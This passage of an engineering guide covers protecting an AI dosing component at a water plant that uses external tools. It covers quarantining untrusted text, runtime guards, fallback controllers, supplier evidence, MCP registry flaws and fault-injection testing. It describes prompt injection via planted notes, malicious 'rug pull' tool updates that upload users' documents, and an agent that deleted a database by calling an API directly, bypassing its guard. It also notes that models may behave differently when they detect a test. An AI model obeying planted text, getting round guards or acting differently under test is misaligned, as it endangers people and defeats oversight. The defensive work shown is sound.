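| Code, then execute | the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | corrupt data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | the software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | plant text in the data that remain |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. Each of their design patterns improves security by restricting the tasks an agent can do. This restriction matters less for a component that does one job, such as setting a chlorine dose, than for an office assistant.

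### Text at the water plant

The plant's ticket system returns only a ticket number and a status, but the operators now want the AI component to know what a technician found. The engineers use the dual-model pattern. A quarantined model with no tools reads the technician's note and chooses one of four answers: "repaired", "no fault found", "sensor removed" or "unclear". Ordinary software discards any other output.

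A choice among four answers carries two bits of information. A planted note could still cause a false answer of "repaired", and the component might then rely on a drifting sensor, but the dosing controls would keep the dose within its limits.

The engineers apply the same approach to everything else that reaches the model that chooses the dose:

| Data | Label on arrival | What reaches the dosing model |
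|---|---|---|
| Measurements in the plant data records | trusted | the numbers |
| Staff comments in the same records | untrusted | nothing |
| Water-quality forecast | untrusted | 24 numbers that have passed the guard |
| Technician's note | untrusted | one of four fixed answers |
| Tool descriptions | untrusted | descriptions written by the plant's engineers |
| Error messages | untrusted | a fixed code, such as "no forecast available" |

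The integrity rule, if applied strictly, would prevent the component from setting a dose after reading the forecast. The engineers therefore make an exception, called endorsement, which allows data that have passed a check to influence an action that normally requires trusted data. This is reasonable for the forecast because an attacker could hardly fit an instruction into a list of 24 turbidity values. The values could still be wrong, so the limits on the dose have to stay.

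The engineers add a requirement:

- SR-6: The model that chooses the dose must not receive free text from any external tool, including tool descriptions and error messages.

SR-6 also keeps useful warnings from the component, such as a note from the forecast company that a tanker has spilled oil upstream. The plant therefore has to send the company's commentary to an operator, who can read it and decide what to do.

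## Checking each tool call before it takes effect

The water plant's dosing model no longer receives free text from tools, but it can still output the wrong dose. To limit the harm, a guard intercepts each outgoing tool call, compares it with the plant's current state and earlier calls, then allows, changes, delays or blocks it.

Because the permission scope is fixed beforehand, it allows a dose of 2.3 mg/L whether the river is murky or clear. A guard that checks current conditions can allow that dose when a storm has made the river murky and block it the next day if the water has cleared.

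The guard has to cover every route to the action. Doshi and colleagues propose intercepting calls outside the AI system, and some current products do so. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies deterministic rules to every tool call. But the PocketOS agent deleted the database by calling Railway's API directly, so a guard on an MCP connection would not have received the request. The plant's guard runs in the dosing controls because every dose command must pass through them to reach the pump.

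### Kinds of check

The simplest checks compare a call with its input schema and with limits on its values. They require few resources, but they miss a wrong value that looks plausible.

Other checks concern the order of calls. For example, a shop's AI assistant should confirm who a customer is before it looks up their order. To enforce this, the guard keeps a record of earlier calls and their results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about sequences of calls on two security benchmarks and found that the rules' value depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. If the record omits where an email address came from, no rule can stop the agent from using one that an attacker supplied.

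State checks use current measurements or database entries. The state may change between the model's decision and the action, so the guard should check as late as possible, but it should not block a call merely because something has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses pairs of scenarios to distinguish changes that invalidate an action from changes that do not matter.

A guard can also simulate a call before carrying it out. With a reliable model of the equipment, it can predict the result and block the call if that result would be unsafe. ToolEmu instead uses a language model to predict what a tool would do. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) object in *AgentSpec* that such simulations are hard to interpret and do not themselves stop an unsafe action.

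None of these checks helps when the component fails to make a call it should make. If the river clears and the component doesn't lower the dose (UCA-1), there is no call to intercept. The dosing controls therefore also check the current dose once a minute, whether or not a request has arrived.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

When a guard blocks a call, something else may have to control the plant. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this called Simplex. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified one stands by. A verified decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

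The controls therefore have to switch before the limit is reached. Suppose the chlorine level in the plant's treated water must not exceed 1.5 mg/L, and dosed water takes ten minutes to reach the sensor. When the controls switch, the water dosed in the previous ten minutes has not yet reached the sensor. In that time, the component may have raised the dose by 0.1 mg/L, and the amount of chlorine that the water uses up may have fallen by 0.2 mg/L, the fastest drop on record. The measured level could then rise by 0.3 mg/L after the switch, so the controls have to switch when the sensor reads 1.2 mg/L.

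Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Many US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that continually calculates whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground ahead, and takes control at the last moment if the pilot has not acted. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, that endorses guarding AI with conventionally engineered components.

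After a switch, the simple controller performs the safety function, so the plant's conventional controller would also need SIL 2 unless the dose limits applied to its commands too. The engineers apply the limits to both controllers.

### AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a language for writing guard rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider.

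The researchers first gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one in six flags was false.

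In tests with a robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the robot also completed fewer of the safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%). The rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of 25 seconds for the programming agent and 10 seconds for the robot.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can block known hazards, but not that engineers would think of every rule they need.

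### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can cover both the order of calls and the state of the tools. One rule lets an agent look up an order only after it has confirmed the customer's identity. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The system works like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
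2. The software reads the relevant tool state and adds the call to its record.
3. A logic solver checks whether any continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules.
4. If none could, the model has to propose a different call. After too many failures, the software returns an error.

Step 3 matters for rules that require a later action. If a rule requires the agent to notify a customer after changing a booking, the agent has not broken the rule as long as it can still send the notification. For safety, such a rule needs a deadline, like the time limit in SR-2.

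The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and on 34 more in which the user tried to make the agent break the rules. It prevented every violation, and agents usually completed more tasks with it than without it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that checks can raise task success, because they block mistakes that would otherwise make the task fail unnoticed. However, the checks added time. With one openly available model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds instead of 333.

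The perfect score follows largely from the design, because the tests measured compliance with the same policies that the software enforced. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tool state during a check. That may be reasonable for a shop's database, but not for a river, which changes by itself. The solver's two-minute time limit would also be too long for a plant that applies a new dose every minute.

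### VeriGuard

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does most of the checking before operation starts. A language model turns a written security request into a short program and a set of formal conditions. Other software then tests the program and tries to prove it meets the conditions. During operation, a language model extracts the values the program needs from the agent's data, and the program decides whether to allow an action.

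The proof does not cover this extraction. If the model reads a dose of 18 mg/L as 1.8, the verified program will allow it. A language model also writes the formal conditions, so a person has to check that they match the original request.

VeriGuard stopped every attack in its main test. In a separate web-browsing test with GPT-4o, it caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

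These are the main results for the three systems:

| Test | Violations without the guard | With the guard | Tasks completed without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, robot | hazardous tasks carried out: 0% to 79%, by category | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Agent-C, retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% of tasks | 0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C, airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% of tasks | 0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
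| VeriGuard, under attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% of attacks | 0% | 42.1% | 63.3% |

The tests used different tasks and definitions of a violation, so the table does not show which system is best. In Kamath and colleagues' own comparison on the retail tasks, an agent using the model Qwen3-32B followed the policies in 84% of tasks with AgentSpec and in all of them with Agent-C.

### Refusals and false alarms

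How a guard responds to a suspicious tool call affects both safety and usefulness. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses using VeriGuard. When VeriGuard blocked the call without explanation, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, the agent completed 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Doing both stopped every attack and raised task completion to 63.3%.

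*LEANGUARD* (2026), whose rules are written in the proof language Lean, found a smaller difference. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals and 68.9% when it did not. The guard blocked every call that its policy denied, while unguarded agents made at least 33 such calls that changed something. It also blocks calls to tools whose effects it cannot determine, such as shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

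False alarms can be much more common. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, engineers would soon face pressure to switch off the guard.

### Who must meet the integrity level

If the guard can keep the dose safe whatever the AI component requests, the component can have a low integrity level or none. The guard then performs the safety function, so SIL 2 applies to its rules as well as to its equipment and sensors.

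A change to the guard's rules needs the same review and testing as a change to its code. The rules are easy to overlook because they look like settings. But if an engineer types 18 instead of 1.8 for the maximum chlorine dose, the guard will work correctly and still allow doses up to ten times the intended limit.

A language model can help write rules, but engineers have to check them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87% of the risky code in the test. But some rules protected only the files named in the examples. One banned a robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant, and another applied a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane. In a single test by Kamath and colleagues, however, model-written rules performed as well as hand-written ones.

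Formal proof does not remove the need for this work. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) explains that a "certified" guard is safe only relative to fixed conditions or stated assumptions. If a rule applies "while the water is clear", a proof can show that the guard obeys the rule, but the sensor still has to detect correctly whether the water is clear.

### Difficulties with guarded designs

Bloomfield and Rushby favour guarded designs because assuring a critical component requires understanding it almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by conventional methods. In their clearest example, an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a fixed area. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is leaving it, and an ordinary guidance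 system can turn the aircraft back.

They also note that this approach is limited because the rules may be incomplete. For example, automatic emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but it cannot prevent all of the 5.9 million accidents that a US study sorted into 37 categories.

The guard may also need the same perception as the AI. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, which usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle", and never predicted her path. A guard that used the same classifications would have had the same problem.

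Some systems, like chlorine dosing, have no safe state to fall back on. A fallback that is normally sensible, such as pulling over after a collision, can also cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver's car threw a pedestrian under a self-driving Cruise car, which then dragged her for several yards while trying to pull over. The guard can also create hazards, because it makes the system more complex.

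They propose several layers of protection, as in nuclear plants. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to provide the full assurance, but the limitation system reduces how often shutdown is needed. In a car, an AI-based guard could serve as the limitation system, with simple emergency braking as the shutdown system.

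*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument that Agent-C and VeriGuard check whether an action fits the user's intent and policies, but not whether the surroundings are suitable or the equipment can carry it out safely. Agent-C can read a database, but an entry may not match the physical world. The paper's case for separate layers is mainly theoretical, but a water plant clearly needs checks on physical measurements as well as on policy.

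The water plant avoids the perception problem because ordinary sensors can measure chlorine and turbidity.

### A second language model as the guard

A language model can act as a guard by judging each proposed call. It does not need formal rules, and it can detect things that are hard to define, such as private information in an email. In Miculicich and colleagues' tests, both a language-model guard and VeriGuard stopped every attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the agent completed only 40% of its tasks under the language-model guard, compared with 63% under VeriGuard.

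Kamath and colleagues got worse results with DynaGuard, a model trained to judge whether an agent follows a policy. With this guard, an agent using Qwen3-32B still broke the rules 23% of the time on the retail tasks. It completed fewer than 10% of the tasks, compared with 26% without a guard.

The main weakness of using a model to check tool calls is that the checker may make the same mistake as the agent. *PolicyGuide* (2026), for example, uses the same model for both. If that model misunderstands a policy, the checker may approve the agent's error. Using a different model for the checker would help, but the same planted text or unusual situation could still mislead both.

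As with the two chlorine monitors, the benefit of a second model depends on the two failing independently. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot feasibly confirm this independence, because some situations are hard for every system. The plant's engineers could use a second model to reduce how often the dosing controls have to intervene, but they could not count it towards SIL 2.

### Human confirmation

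Doshi and colleagues warn that people become less attentive when they have to confirm too many actions, an effect psychologists call habituation. Hospitals have long had this problem with drug safety alerts. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those alerts were unimportant, but people who often see unimportant alerts also learn to dismiss serious ones.

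The water plant's component could request a new dose every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, operators would see a dangerous one about every ten days, and by then they would probably be approving requests out of habit. They might also have little basis for a decision if the screen showed only the requested dose and the component's explanation.

Confirmation works better for rare decisions, where the person has time to think and information that does not come from the AI component. If nobody answers, the guard should refuse the request. Even with time and independent information, process engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by no more than a factor of ten, whereas a SIL 2 function that acts on demand has to reduce it by at least a factor of a hundred. At the plant, an operator's approval therefore cannot override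 the dose limits.

### Guard rules for the chlorine dose

The engineers write three rules for the dosing controls:

| Rule | Condition | If a request breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| G-1 | while the incoming water is below 10 NTU, the dose is at most 1.8 mg/L | apply 1.8 mg/L instead |
| G-2 | before each increase, the chlorine sensor has given a valid reading at least 10 minutes after the previous increase | delay the request until that reading arrives |
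| G-3 | the predicted chlorine level in the treated water is between 0.3 and 1.2 mg/L | block the request, keep the present dose and alert the operator |

G-1 quantifies SR-1. It also follows Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to use different simple guards for different conditions, with an assured detector to select the right one. Here, the detector is a turbidity sensor. G-2 stops the component from raising the dose again before anyone can measure the effect of the last increase. G-3 uses a simple simulation in which the guard calculates how much chlorine the water is using up and subtracts that from the requested dose. G-3's lower limit sets the minimum dose that SR-3 requires.

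Suppose a storm is ending. The river's turbidity has fallen to 12 NTU, the chlorine dose is 2.2 mg/L, and the chlorine sensor reads 1.15 mg/L, so the water is using up 1.05 mg/L. The forecast predicts a second storm, and the component requests a dose of 2.3 mg/L.

The request passes every permission check because the dose is between 1.0 and 2.5 mg/L, the change is only 0.1 mg/L, and the component's credential is valid. It also passes G-1, because the river is still above 10 NTU, and G-2, because the last increase was two hours ago. But it fails G-3, because the predicted chlorine level is 2.3 − 1.05 = 1.25 mg/L. At the height of the storm, when the water was using up 1.6 mg/L, the same request would have left 0.7 mg/L and the guard would have allowed it.

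After blocking the request, the controls write the current dose to the plant data records. The component reads it there, so it does not proceed as if the higher dose had taken effect.

G-3 depends on the chlorine sensor. If the sensor read 0.3 mg/L too low, G-3 would predict 0.95 mg/L and allow the request, although the true level would reach 1.25 mg/L. G-1 does not use that sensor, so it would still reduce the dose to 1.8 mg/L once the river's turbidity fell below 10 NTU.

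## Getting evidence from suppliers and managing changes to their tools

The dose limits protect the water whatever the forecast company does, but the checks on its forecasts suit only the service the plant's engineers tested. If the company replaces its weather model, the 50 NTU limit on sudden changes may start to reject good forecasts or accept bad ones. The engineers need to know how the service fails and when it changes, and often only the supplier can tell them.

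### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should ask for six things:

- the intended use, including any uses the supplier advises against
- known defects, and how customers will learn of new ones
- failure behaviour, such as whether a service that loses its data returns an error or yesterday's answer
- the version policy, including how long a customer can stay on one version
- notice of changes to data and trained models as well as to code
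- access for testing, both before the buyer relies on the tool and after each change

The answers belong in the contract, because a supplier can change its website as easily as its software.

### Safety manuals and records of use

Under IEC 61508, this information goes into a safety manual. According to The 61508 Association, existing software that performs any part of a safety function needs one. The manual defines the configuration to which the supplier's claims apply, lists outstanding faults and missing features, describes how the software handles faults, and sets rules for the buyer. It must also state any remaining risks the buyer takes on and disclose if the supplier never considered security.

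The buyer must also justify using the software by showing that its makers followed IEC 61508, that it has proved reliable in use, or that a later assessment found its development good enough even though the makers did not follow the standard.

Proof from use requires auditable records of how many copies are running and a database of reported faults. Bulk licences that nobody can trace do not count. Engineers also need about 3 million hours of use without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a program has fewer than 10⁻⁶ such failures per hour, the SIL 2 limit. One copy would take 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand copies would take 125 days, if the software stayed the same throughout.

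### Components built before the customer is known

A supplier of general-purpose components cannot know every system its customers will build. ISO 26262 therefore allows a "safety element out of context", which a supplier develops to an ASIL by assuming its safety requirements and how customers will use it. ZVEI explains that the supplier's claims hold only if those assumptions match the real system. If they do not, the customer has to add safety measures or choose another component.

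Suppose the supplier of the plant's dosing controls sold its dose limiter in this way under the equivalent rules of IEC 61508, and assumed a water flow of at least 200 cubic metres an hour. If the plant's flow sometimes fell to 50 at night, the engineers could not rely on the limiter at those times without further evidence. They would also have to make sure functions they do not need, such as remote updates, stayed switched off.

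### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has rules for software whose supplier provides little or no evidence. It calls this software "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). The term covers generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records.

The device maker must record the software's name, manufacturer and exact version. For the two stricter software classes, it must also state what the device needs the software to do, specify the hardware and other software required to run it, and check any published list of known faults for any that could contribute to a hazard. The device maker handles updates to the software through its own change process.

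This approach is useful for external tools because the buyer does most of the work and can start without the supplier's help. But a fault list contains only faults that someone has found and published, so an empty list may just mean that few people have looked for them.

### How engineers qualify development tools

Standards ask for less evidence about a development tool when something else would catch its errors. Part 8 of ISO 26262 uses two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection runs from TD1, for high confidence that someone or something will prevent or detect the malfunction, to TD3, for low confidence. Together they set the tool confidence level (TCL):

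| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. In one of ZVEI's examples, a program that generates code from a design is at TCL3 if nobody systematically tests its output, but at TCL1 if developers fully verify the code through tests, reviews and analysis. For TCL2 and TCL3, the evidence can come from earlier use, the tool's development process, compliance with a safety standard or tests of the tool itself.

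DO-330, aviation's document on tool qualification, has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the tool's role and on how critical the aircraft software is. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1, while a test tool that could miss an error but not introduce one generally needs TQL-5. As with cars, a tool needs no qualification if developers verify its output by other means.

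### Applying this logic to tools in operation

These rules do not cover tools that an AI component uses during operation, but engineers can apply the same reasoning. A wrong forecast can change the chlorine dose, so its impact corresponds to TI2. The dosing controls would stop the error from causing an overdose, so the plant needs little evidence from the forecast company for that hazard. Nothing reliably detects a forecast that only wastes chlorine, so engineers have to rate detection separately for each hazard.

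The reasoning is weaker for a tool in operation, because the plant may have only minutes to find an error before overdosed water leaves it. It fails for a service that changes every day, because each version runs for only 24 hours and a record of 3 million hours is almost entirely about other versions. A new version can also weaken the plant's checks. For example, if the supplier adopts the weather model that one of the checks uses, the tool and the check could make the same error.

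### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, suppliers of some tools will have a legal duty to help. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The provider is generally the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) does not mention notice of changes, so the provider should ask for that explicitly.

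The duty does not apply to third parties that release tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many MCP servers are open source, so their developers have no duty to the provider under this paragraph.

The provider still has duties of its own under Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, including those from interaction with other systems. The article suggests doing this through redundancy and fail-safe plans. The system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. A provider therefore could not excuse an overdose by showing that the false data came from a free tool.

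A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both articles. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Annex III uses include safety components in the supply of water.

The plant's AI component may not count as high-risk. The Act's original 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health or property. The AI component performs no safety function, and the dose limits should prevent its failures from harming anyone, but a regulator might assess the component as if those limits were absent.

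### Defects in MCP registries

Developers publish MCP servers in online catalogues called registries. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for signs of security weaknesses and flagged 11.1% for at least one serious weakness. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated the true figure at about 7.6%. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper authentication. A server's popularity did not reliably indicate how safe it was.

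The scan found no tool description with openly hostile instructions, although it could have missed disguised ones. Li and Gao (2025) examined four other registries in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations. In the worst registry, 4.44% of servers were vulnerable.

Many servers do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 servers drawn at random. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools with no fatal schema errors, so a valid schema does not show that a tool is well built.

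These studies measured different things, so their rates cannot be combined. They suggest that an engineer choosing a tool from a registry is much more likely to come across a neglected tool than an openly malicious one. None shows how many tools hide harmful code behind an innocent description.

### Changes after approval

A "rug pull" is a harmful change to a tool that users have already approved. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper program that keeps its name and version number while new code searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads them. Software that recognises tools by name and version would not ask the user to approve the new code. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that a supplier can make many changes, each too small to raise an alarm.

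Honest suppliers also change their tools. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed their description, destination or other details while keeping the same identifiers, and that 370 had moved to a different host. Most of the moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of changes to the tools' own definitions.

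Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured slower change, with 11.9% of registry entries and 3.3% of their descriptions changing within 30 days. Kraishan's figure is higher partly because it leaves out servers with only one version and covers up to eleven months. Rechecking only the tools that have changed most in the past would miss most new changes. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes, and the whole catalogue at regular intervals. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file is edited.

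**Pinned versions and approved schemas.** Pinning a tool means accepting only the exact version that engineers approved. This works for software the plant runs itself, but it delays security fixes. Engineers can also pin the tool's input schema and description, but then they have to decide which changes need a new approval.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real case in which a tool that runs commands on a computer gained an optional argument for choosing the command interpreter. All existing calls still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter might not restrict another. The paper's survey of eight MCP clients and scanners found none that asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting a wider range of inputs, though this could not be determined for two of them.

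They then compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 servers:

| When the rule asks for approval again | Requests | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| any change to the input schema or description | 2,004 | changed behaviour behind the same text |
| any change to the input schema | 1,197 | the above, and changed descriptions |
| a schema change that would make some old calls fail | 617 | the above, and 412 changes that let a tool accept something new |
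| a schema change that might let the tool accept something new | 645 | changed behaviour and changed descriptions |

The last rule, which the paper proposes, triggers a review about half as often as the second. It would suit a company with hundreds of tools. The water plant has only four, so its engineers can review every change. The dosing model never reads suppliers' tool descriptions, but a change to one is a sign to the engineers that the tool may now behave differently.

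A signed manifest, which lists a tool's contents and carries the publisher's digital signature, helps detect tampering on the way to the customer. But as Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, a signature proves who published the software, not what it does. The customer also needs a way to withdraw trust. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system that admits only servers with a verified clearance. The system's developers say it is already in production, but it cannot yet revoke an individual clearance.

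In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their pinned versions had not changed. A pinned program can still call an online service whose data or model has changed, so the version number may cover only part of what produces the answer.

One way to detect changes in a tool is to record its responses when it is known to be good, then repeat some of the requests later and compare the results. This detects only changes that affect the responses to those requests. In one experiment, two altered tools always passed because no recorded request triggered the difference. The method also cannot detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying data elsewhere.

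To check an update, the plant has to ask the company to rerun past days from stored inputs, because live forecasts change with the weather. If an update alters the forecast on one day in 20, a random set of 60 past days has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected day. The set should also include the worst storms on record, since a random set could easily miss them.

### Vetting tools before admission

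Engineers can also examine a tool before they connect it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system that collects evidence from the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in trial runs with simulated services, and its source code. The system then applies fixed logical rules to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely.

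They tested the system on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools were altered versions of real open-source tools that kept their original descriptions and functions:

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| plus operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
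| plus trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Descriptions alone were useless because the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones. Source code exposed one more malicious tool but also led the system to reject two harmless tools with powerful functions, one of which controlled a computer's command line. No harmless tool gained unrestricted admission, so a company using these rules would have to accept restrictions on every tool.

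ToolGuardian also checks individual calls during operation, and it classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake developed those scenarios alongside the rules, so they caution that the result does not show how the system would perform in real use. ToolGuardian is not meant to prove that a tool works correctly. It does not cover attacks on the operating system, the hardware or the language model, and it covers prompt injection only when the injection leads to unsafe tool behaviour.

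The plant cannot get most of this evidence for the forecast service, which runs on the company's computers. It can read the service's documentation and observe its responses, but it cannot monitor the operating system or read the code.

### When a supplier provides nothing

The 61508 Association says that software without evidence cannot be part of a safety-related system. If the supplier provides no evidence, the tool may still be usable, because the buyer can sometimes produce it. The buyer can freeze a version of a program library, read the code and test it, or record how an online service performs.

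Such records accumulate slowly. If the plant logged 20 storms in a year and the forecast missed two, the measured miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. That range is far too wide to support a safety function, though it may be enough to decide whether the forecast is worth paying for.

If there is not enough evidence about a tool, no safety function may depend on it. No safety function at the plant depends on the forecast, so the plant can use the service even if the company answers no questions. The plant would then benefit less, because the engineers would have to keep the checks strict and discard more good forecasts.

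### Evidence for the water-quality forecast

The engineers send the forecast company this list:

| Request | What the plant asks for | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | the rivers and conditions the forecast suits, and whether the terms allow its use in water treatment | get legal advice, and use the forecast only within conditions the plant has tested |
| Known defects | a monthly list of open faults and missed storms | keep the plant's own record |
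| Failure behaviour | an error message when data are missing, never old or invented values | rely on the age and range checks |
| Data sources | the weather models and river gauges behind the forecast | compare its past errors with those of the national weather service |
| Version policy | a version number in every reply, covering the model and data sources as well as the code | repeat the tests every week |
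| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version still running | stop using the forecast after any change the plant detects, until engineers have tested it |
| Access for testing | reruns of 60 past days and the ten worst storms | compare live forecasts with later measurements |
| Security | a call within 24 hours if an attacker may have altered the service | rely on the gateway, the guard and the dose limits |

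The company agrees to everything except the reruns, so the engineers can add a requirement:

- SR-7: The AI component must not receive a forecast from a version of the service that the plant's engineers have not approved.

The guard enforces SR-7 by comparing the version number in each reply with an approved list. The 30 days of parallel running let the component keep using the old version while the new one is tested. Without this overlap, monthly releases with two days of testing each would leave the component without a forecast about 7% of the time.

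SR-7 relies on the company to change the number whenever it changes the service. Without reruns, the engineers can detect an unannounced change only by comparing forecasts with what later happens in the river. At 20 storms a year, they could need many months to notice that the forecast had become worse at predicting them.

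## Testing the interface and arguing that it is safe

The water plant's interface now has seven safety requirements and three guard rules, but any of them could fail in practice. A technician might connect a cable to the wrong computer, or the guard's code might mishandle a missing value. Engineers therefore test the finished interface, then write down why the design and test results justify using it.

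### Injecting faults into tool results

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and check that the system handles it as designed. For an external tool, they can put a small program in its place that returns bad results on command. The inventory lists four ways a tool can fail, and each needs tests:

| Fault | What the engineers inject | Required result | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
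| Wrong | a forecast that passes every check and predicts 80 NTU, while the river stays at 5 NTU | the dose stays at or below 1.8 mg/L | this believable error cannot cause an overdose in clear water |
| Late | a four-hour-old forecast in a new message | the guard discards it | the guard checks the age of the forecast, not of the message |
| Missing | no set-points from the set-point service | the conventional controller takes over within the time limit | SR-2 works on the real equipment |
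| Malicious | a technician's note that tells the model to request the highest dose | the dosing model receives one of four fixed answers | the note's text cannot reach the dosing model by this route |

If the AI component ignores the false forecast, the dosing controls never have to limit the dose, so the test can miss a fault in them. The engineers therefore also replace the component with a program that requests the highest dose at every opportunity. If the dose stays within its limits, they know that the limits do not depend on the component behaving correctly.

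Tests of the AI component need realistic tools, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using a language model to simulate tools, based on 120,000 recorded sessions of coding agents. A discriminator then tried to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. At first, it failed only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original code and a database of earlier tool results, among other aids, the failure rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI used the simulation to estimate how often a model would misbehave, but a similar simulator could also be used for fault injection by returning convincing false results.

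### Attempting to exceed permissions

To test the permission scope, engineers send requests just inside and just outside each limit. For the dose range, they try 0.99, 1.00, 2.50 and 2.51 mg/L. For the rate limit, they try increases of 0.1 mg/L at 10:12 and 10:15, because a limit that restarted every quarter-hour would allow both. They also try an expired credential, a command to change the maximum dose, and a direct connection that bypasses MCP, as the PocketOS agent's request did.

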